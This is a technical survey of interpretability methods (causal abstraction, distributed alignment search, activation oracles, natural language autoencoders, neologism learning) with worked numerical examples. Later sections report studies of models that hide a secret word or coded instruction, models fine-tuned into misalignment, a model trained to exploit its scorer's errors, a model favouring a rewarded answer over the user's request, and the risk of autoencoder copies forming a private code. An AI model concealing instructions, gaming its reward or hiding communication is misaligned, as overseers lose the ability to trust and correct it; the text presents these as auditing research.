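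Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. This is good evidence that the graphs rank effects fairly well, but they predict exact changes less accurately. One layer after an intervention, changes in the corrected replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with changes in the original model, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their predicted values up to a chosen layer, so agreement before that layer is guaranteed and doesn't test the predictions. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

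### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a model processes a fact shows where to edit it. They found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were not a good guide to which layers were best to edit. They also point out that a successful edit in one place doesn't show that editing works better where the localisation is stronger, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other place would work better.

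Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B, then steered those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. Steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering 16 random heads, and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. So far, the evidence suggested that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

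But the researchers had calculated the steering directions from the same activations they used to choose the heads, which favours those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The trained edit worked about as well at the chosen heads as fine-tuning throughout the model, but it often worked just as well at random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own, although probes had not predicted truthfulness well from any of those five.

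A likely reason is that all heads add their results to the same residual stream, so a trained edit can use almost any head to send a signal to later layers, even one the model would not normally send from there. The result shows that a successful edit is weak evidence about location unless equally well-trained edits fail elsewhere. The 16 heads may still play a part in truthfulness, and they did have a small advantage when the model had to rate fixed answers.

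### Activations the model never produces

A prediction can also fail because the intervention puts the network into a state that no input would produce. This happened in the toy network when a patch changed h1 but not h2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying enough values between runs will produce such a state, unless every combination of the units' natural values can also occur naturally.

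Whether this matters depends on what the rest of the network does with the new state. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, x1 to x4, which feed three hidden units:

- k1 = max(0, 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.5·x4 − 0.5)
- k2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5)
- k3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)

The network assigns an input to class A if k1 + k2 + k3 is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and steering adds this difference to the states of class B.

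| State | Activations | k1 | k2 | k3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

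Steering gives the intended class in both cases, but in the first it works only through k3, which is never active on natural inputs. Checking only the output would not reveal this problem, which Makelov and colleagues raised about dormant units. An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

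An investigator can detect the problem by comparing the activations after an intervention with natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. The distance between two samples of natural activations gives a baseline. Three common methods produced distances above this baseline: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping learned subspaces between runs. An investigator can also look for units that become active only after interventions, as k3 does. Failing either check doesn't prove that a result is wrong. For example, a change that no later layer responds to doesn't undermine claims about the output.

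Averages of natural states are not always safe replacements for steered states. In the example, moving the steered state to the nearest average of natural class A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which switches k3 off, and the network returns to class B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. But the corrected state is also unnatural, since it lies halfway between the two states of class A, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. The correction also removes the effect in the second case, where steering worked through k1, a unit that class A normally uses.

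Training the intervention to stay close to natural states has worked better. Grant and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the changed activations and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. When they swapped learned subspaces in a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without reducing the share of swaps that had the expected effect. In a small artificial task, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspaces worked better on classes left out of training. The evidence for this last benefit comes only from artificial tasks, and a hidden unit may still switch on even when the distance is smaller.

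Heyman and Vandeputte apply a similar idea to steering by training the steered activations to match those that a prompt produces. They tested their method on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in a small Llama model. Ordinary steering in a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, although later layers partly corrected this. With their method, the activations from the tenth layer on were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by a differently worded prompt with the same meaning.

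## Matching a network's causal structure to a known algorithm

An attribution graph is built from variables found inside a network. An investigator can also start from an algorithm that people already understand and ask whether the network computes its answers the same way. If it does, each step of the algorithm has a counterpart in the network, and we know what that counterpart means and what changing it will do. *Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a network matches an algorithm in this way.

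According to this theory, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network. Let N(x, i) be the state of the network on input x after intervention i, and let A be the same for the algorithm. A function τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a function ω translates the interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

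τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), ω(i))

for every input x and every intervention i that ω can translate. So it must make no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. Giving the same answers on ordinary inputs is only the case in which nobody intervenes. Two very different algorithms can pass that test.

### Swapping a partial sum

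The Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. On [1, 3, 5], this algorithm has a partial sum of 4 and an output of 9. On [4, 5, 6], the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] but replace its partial sum with the 9 from the second run, it returns 9 + 5 = 14.

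This swap is an *interchange intervention*. In a network it is the same operation as activation patching, but here we can use the algorithm to work out in advance exactly what the output should be. The following results are for the toy network from earlier, where h1 = a + b, h2 = a + b, h3 = c and the output is h1 + h3.

| Unit copied from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] | Output | Expected if the unit holds the partial sum |
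|---|---|---|
| h1 | 14 | 14 |
| h2 | 9 | 14 |
| h3 | 10 | 14 |

As before, h1 plays the role of the partial sum, h3 plays the role of the third number (4 + 6 = 10), and h2 plays no role.

Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the inputs are random digits, h1 has an IIA of 100%. The idle unit h2 has an IIA of 6.7% because two inputs sometimes have the same partial sum, and h3 has an IIA of 5.5% because of a similar coincidence. Chance agreement is much more common when there are only two possible answers, so an IIA means little unless we know the IIA of a variable with no role.

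### When no single unit holds the variable

A network may implement an algorithm even though none of its units matches any of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. The network receives two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

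h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and it answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

If h1 is the counterpart of x1, copying h1 from a run on [1, 1] into a run on [0, 1] should change the answer to "yes". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "no". Over all 16 pairs of inputs, swapping h1 gives the expected answer 15 times, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap that did nothing would still give the expected answer for 12 of the 16 pairs.

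Now define two new variables by rotating the hidden units through 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 and y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2.

Apart from rounding, y1 equals x1 and y2 equals x2. Copying y1 between the same two runs gives the network the state it would have on [1, 1], and it outputs "yes". The IIA is now 100%. The network did implement the algorithm, and the earlier failure came from looking for the variable in a single unit.

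*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a rotation by training, in these steps:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions k for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Swap the variable's value in the algorithm and record its output as the target.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both sets of activations. Replace k of the rotated coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
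5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the target becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many pairs, measure the IIA, preferably on pairs that the training did not use.

If r₁ to r_k are the directions assigned to the variable, step 4 changes the base activations h to

h + Σ (rᵢ·h′ − rᵢ·h) rᵢ,

where h′ is the list of activations on the source input. With k = 1, this is ordinary patching along one direction.

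### The result on hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects within each pair are the same or if the objects within each pair are different. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get "yes", while (A, B, C, C) gets "no". A network with three hidden layers learned to do this perfectly.

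The researchers compared three algorithms, which differ in what they compute before the final answer. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable. The last column shows the better result from two methods that could only assign whole neurons. Chance is about 0.50.

| Intermediate variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
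|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

All three algorithms always give the right answer, so the network's ordinary outputs could not have distinguished them. The interventions favour the algorithm that checks both pairs, which would have been hard to see without a rotation. The figures are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they are somewhat too high. The 0.90 in the second row is probably too low, though. A network that represents both equalities must also represent the first, so the search seems to have missed the best rotation. With 32 neurons per layer, the same algorithm reached 0.99.

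Even a perfect IIA leaves some doubt about what the variable represents. The first layer might have stored the objects, and later layers might have compared them. To test this, Geiger and colleagues looked for a part of the "first pair is equal" variable that held the identity of the first object. The IIA was 0.51, so the network seems to have stored whether the pair was equal and discarded the objects.

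The researchers got the opposite result with BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, for example "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. Using DAS, they found a variable in layer 9 that behaved exactly like the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But they could split it into parts that held the identities of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the variable represented the two words rather than the relation between them.

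### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable has the effect that the algorithm predicts. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the same kind of hypothesis mainly by making changes that should have no effect. The investigator states what information each part of the network carries, then replaces each part's activations with those from a random input for which that information is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

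On the input [1, 3, 5], the toy network outputs 4 + 5 = 9. If h1 carries only the sum of the first two numbers, we may take its value from the run on [2, 2, 7] instead. If h3 carries only the third number, we may take its value from [8, 0, 5], and we may take h2 from any input. The output is still 9 after these replacements. If h1 carried only whether the sum is odd or even, we could also take its value from [4, 4, 1], but this changes the output to 13, which refutes that hypothesis.

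Causal scrubbing is good at exposing claims that leave something out, but worse at exposing those that include too much. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. If a network stored a variable in a curved or tangled form, we might want an alignment map that could untangle it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that allowing every invertible map makes the whole notion empty. Under five assumptions, there is a map under which any given network implements any given algorithm for the task, with an IIA of 100%:

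1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state of activations that would produce it without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
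5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the map itself performing the algorithm's computation. If a network adds three numbers and has a different state for every input, an invertible map can relabel the states so that each new coordinate identifies the entire input. For example, the map might send the state for [1, 3, 5] to (17, 17) and the state for [4, 5, 6] to (42, 42), where the first coordinate is meant to hold the partial sum. The first coordinate determines the partial sum because it determines the entire input.

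Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused state of the network. We choose a state on which the network happens to output 14. Doing the same for every other combination gives a perfect IIA. We never run out of suitable states, because they form a continuum and the combinations are countable.

We could equally have claimed that the network adds the *last* two numbers first. That algorithm predicts 1 + 11 = 12 after the swap, so we would have chosen a state that outputs 12. The network's weights are the same in both cases, and only the map differs. Newman's objection relies on this same freedom to choose the map, which remains even when we include interventions.

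The result depends heavily on the second assumption. In the toy network, [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 5] produce identical activations, so no map of the hidden layer could recover the sum of the last two numbers, which is 8 in one case and 7 in the other. We can therefore rule out some algorithms when a network discards information. Large models discard little, which makes algorithms harder to rule out. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models because some have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

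A proof that a map exists doesn't show whether anyone could find it, so the researchers trained non-linear maps, built from invertible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the correct one of two names. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is mentioned first or second. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. Those models cannot do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that they can.

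Learning a map was not always this easy. On hierarchical equality, the non-linear maps never got much above 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object, although that object still seemed to be recoverable from the activations. A repeat of the language experiment used five differently trained versions of the largest model, and the search failed on one that had learned the task. But an investigator cannot rely on such failures to expose a wrong hypothesis, because better training might remove them.

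### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues tested this restriction on two networks they had trained to do the same task with different algorithms, so they knew which algorithm each one should match. The task is to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each record whether two objects are equal. This is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)", which gives two algorithms. The first has the intermediate variables "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the second has "Q" and "P or R".

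With linear maps, the algorithm that each network used had a perfect IIA in the second layer, while the wrong algorithm scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly, so only the linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one. This is good evidence that linear maps reject wrong algorithms. But the test provides no evidence that ordinary training stores variables linearly, because the training here had placed the variables in particular units, where a linear map was bound to find them.

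Whether a network stores its variables linearly is partly an empirical question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. No linear map can separate the two. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. One reason to expect linear storage is that later layers can easily read information in that form.

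Linear maps can overfit too. When its inventors applied DAS to networks with random weights, the IIA stayed at chance for small hidden layers but rose once the layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. Sutter and colleagues also found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task. Results from a linear map on a wide layer should therefore still be compared with results from an untrained network.

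### Penalising complexity

We could allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. How complex a map has to be is also useful information. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers achieved this only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, with their IIA roughly following the model's performance on the task. Training seems to have put the variable into a form that simpler maps can capture.

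It is hard to decide how much an extra layer must improve accuracy to be justified. If a linear map scores 0.85 and a two-layer map scores 0.99, the theory doesn't determine which to believe. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. One proposal was to use control tasks to subtract what a probe can memorise, and according to Sutter and colleagues, others have since applied these tasks to causal abstraction. Comparing results on trained and untrained networks matters more than the map's absolute complexity. We can learn something about training from a two-layer map that works on the trained network and fails on an untrained copy, but not from an eight-layer map that works on both.

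The choice also affects how we compare methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, scores methods on how well they locate known causal variables in language models, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. This fits the earlier results on probing and steering, but DAS also has the advantage of training on the algorithm's predictions, while an SAE learns its features without them. In a shared task based on MIB later that year, one team improved on the existing scores partly by using non-linear projections. The theorem would lead us to expect a more flexible map to score higher whether or not the variable is there, so such gains are convincing only if the same map fails on a network with random weights.

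### Demanding generalisation

The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. In the language experiment, the training and test sentences were different but shared the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the complicated maps failed on the network with random weights. On the trained network, a non-linear map still had perfect IIA, and a linear map did reasonably well.

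This is the strongest practical reply because it rejects the spurious match without assuming how the network stores information, though it seems to me the wrong place to look for a formal proof.

A map that works on new names could still fail on a different style of sentence. When a map fails on new inputs, the cause can be unclear, because the network itself may use a different algorithm on unfamiliar inputs.

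Geiger, Harding and Icard use generalisation to separate implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map matches the two, because we can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that works out whether the first pair is equal but never uses the result, computing the final answer directly from all four objects instead. Under a suitable map, this circuit still implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. But changing the first equality requires both fixing the value of the unused variable and rewriting the rule that produces the answer. Most people would say that the circuit does not really work by comparing the two pairs. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to what we want from explanations. If a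 child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too, but this circuit gives us no reason to expect that.

Some evidence suggests that good alignments help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that locating causal variables using only linear maps helped predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task. One task asked whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version gave the price in another currency.

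### Several algorithms in one network

Even with a restricted map, there may be no single right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who proved that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a less clear-cut version of the problem in GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly, and used DAS to search each of its 12 layers for seven possible intermediate variables: the three numbers, the three pairwise sums, and the total.

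Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each separate number. By layer 11, it could locate only the total. In between, the sums of two numbers had intermediate scores, and none fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at the second number cannot use the third. The order of addition hypothesized at the start of this section therefore fits better than the other two, but the hypothesis is only partly true of this model.

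The total had a perfect IIA in every layer, including the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. The total is the algorithm's only intermediate variable and passes straight to the output, so a swap only has to make the model give the source input's answer, and copying everything relevant about the source input is enough to do that. A high IIA is therefore easiest to get for an algorithm that specifies little about the intermediate steps.

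Pîslar and colleagues respond by combining algorithms. Their combined model applies one algorithm to some inputs and another to others, and leaves the intermediate steps unspecified for the rest. They report both the IIA and the share of inputs for which the model specifies those steps. At every level of IIA, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms did, both on addition and on a logic task. Reporting both measures is good practice because an investigator could otherwise raise the IIA by covering fewer inputs. But the intermediate IIA scores do not prove that GPT-2 switches between algorithms, because a rotation that captures only part of a variable would also lower the IIA.

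### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

For many tasks, nobody can write down a plausible algorithm to test. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. If a small model works in the same way as a large one, an investigator could study the small one and apply the findings to both.

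Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they use a sample:

1. Find the components of each model that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those components to make variants of the model. Each variant should still work in the same way as the original.
3. Check whether the first model's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second model. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, in both directions.
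4. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat the whole comparison with new variants.

If the two models work in the same way, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. Let s be the number of times it is closer in n rounds of two comparisons. The score, which they call *congruity*, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 10 rounds, there are 20 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if the variant is closer in 10 of them, 0.5 if it is closer in 15, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

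Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and each had 100 variants. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

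Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of finishing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same circuit but the two families use different ones. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why.

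Similar activations do not always mean similar algorithms. Sun and Toneva prove that

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + errors,

where d(A₁, A₂) is the distance between the two interpretations and d_repr is the distance between the models' activations. Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ from each other. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, κ is large, and even identical activations guarantee little. Allowing every alignment map is the extreme case, because then any network implements any algorithm.

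An investigator using this method must already know which components matter for the task, though they do not have to state the algorithm. Without that knowledge, the variants may not work in the same way as the original. For the name task, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier studies that had identified these components. Because the comparison uses linear maps, two networks that run the same algorithm could also look unrelated if they store its variables in differently curved forms.

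## Asking a trained reader what a variable represents

Congruity can show that two networks work alike without showing what any of their variables represents. To find that out, the methods covered so far need something to compare the variable with, such as labels, a pattern of distances or an algorithm. A *reader model* is a language model trained to describe activations or answer questions about them. An investigator can ask it in words what a variable represents, but deciding whether to believe the answer is harder.

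### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a reader model that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model, the model whose activations they want to understand. The investigator runs the target model on a text, records its activations at one or more tokens, and writes the oracle a prompt such as

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

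The three isolated question marks are placeholders for three recorded activations. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h is (0, 10) and v is (3, 4), the program adds (6, 8) and the result is (6, 18). It would also add (6, 8) if v were (30, 40), so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size.

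Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about an assistant's instructions, such as what tone they told it to adopt.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven labelled datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations, which need no labels.

They then tested whether an oracle could report something that appears nowhere in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while these models were declining to reveal the word, then asked the oracle what it was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction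 that it would not disclose. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. The oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so these results are good evidence that they can generalise.

The results on planted misalignment are weaker. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful advice about money, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a request for a joke, and asked it what was happening in the text. An AI agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. It averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent named the topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was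 bad. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the maximum, because five of the six models hardly misbehaved outside their topic. But the grading scale also gave higher marks for noticing that something was wrong with the training on that topic, so the oracle helped the agent find the topic of the training but not the misalignment.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's question-and-answer training requires answers that somebody already knows. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026, get their main training signal from the activations themselves. They resemble sparse autoencoders, except that a piece of text takes the place of the list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the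 target model. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 1 minus this loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If that distance is 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 leaves an average squared error of 0.15.

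Training has two stages. In the first, another language model writes summaries of what a model reading various texts would be "thinking about", and the two copies learn to translate between these summaries and the corresponding activations. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second, the verbaliser samples several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that produce better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

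The loss doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments that skipped the first stage, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

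An NLA can suggest a hypothesis that nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language.

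Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI agent auditing a model trained to exploit known errors in the system that had scored its answers. With an NLA, the agent could discover this motive without searching the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer near the middle of the model mentioned the scoring system, but those from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits the system had encouraged.

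### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

If a description is right about what a variable does, editing the description should give a useful forecast of what happens when the variable changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the second line exists, already mentions a rabbit. The test had four steps:

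1. Replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description.
2. Pass the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, giving R(z) and R(z′).
3. Compute the difference Δ = R(z′) − R(z).
4. Add α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖ to the model's activation h at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet.

Using the difference cancels errors that the two reconstructions share. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time. Some other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan for the rhyme.

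This is some evidence that the activation carries a plan, but the edited description repeats the word "mouse" many times, so the change might simply make that word more likely. A further experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers as the answer, and the model gave more odd numbers than after a random change to the activation. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

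*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. Interventions directly test whether a description is faithful, meaning that the role it gives a state is the one the state plays in producing the output. Reconstruction tests only whether the activation can be recovered from the text. Even the rabbit experiment tests faithfulness only for the edited words taken together. It didn't test the description's claim that the couplet came from a collection headed "Foolish poetry!", because the edit left that claim unchanged.

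### Giving a concept a new word

Both kinds of reader describe a variable in existing words, which may not fit a concept that people lack. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead add a new word to the model's vocabulary and ask the model about it. They first collect answers that show a concept, such as one-sentence answers, and pair them with prompts that end "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. Training then adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word, so that the word makes such answers more probable. To apply this to an opaque variable, an investigator could train the word on texts that the model writes when the variable is high.

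The investigator then asks the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a description of the answers the word calls for. The investigator checks the reply with *plug-in evaluation*, which means replacing the new word in the prompt with the reply and measuring whether the answers change in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues did this with seven concepts and the small model Gemma-3-4B. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

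| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

In an earlier experiment, the model gave a stranger synonym, "lack", for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. It also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Without these tests, people would probably have dismissed "lack" as a mistake.

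Many of the other synonyms may come from the starting point of training, when each new word was a copy of an existing one, either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms included "exact" and "precise" for the short-answer word and "solitary" and "lone" for the "like" word, and these are closer in meaning to the starting words than to the concepts. Asking the same question about each new word before training would show which synonyms the training added.

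Plug-in evaluation also tests a description's effect, not its meaning. The long description of the wrong-answer word told the model to reply with random words or refuse to engage. That produces more wrong answers than the training examples contained, but it isn't what "wrong" means. Because people chose all seven concepts, the experiment also doesn't show that the method can explain a concept people lack. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the same work, acknowledges that nobody has established when models can describe their new words.

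### Invented details

Reader models' descriptions often contain false claims. For example, an NLA's description of a text about Korean history included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

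A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence for each sentence of a description, yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that it is the main criterion NLA users apply. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the problem by comparing true accounts of activations with rivals. The true account won all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other activations, but only 56% to 64% when they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one to four false claims. So a description can identify an activation almost perfectly and still get important details wrong.

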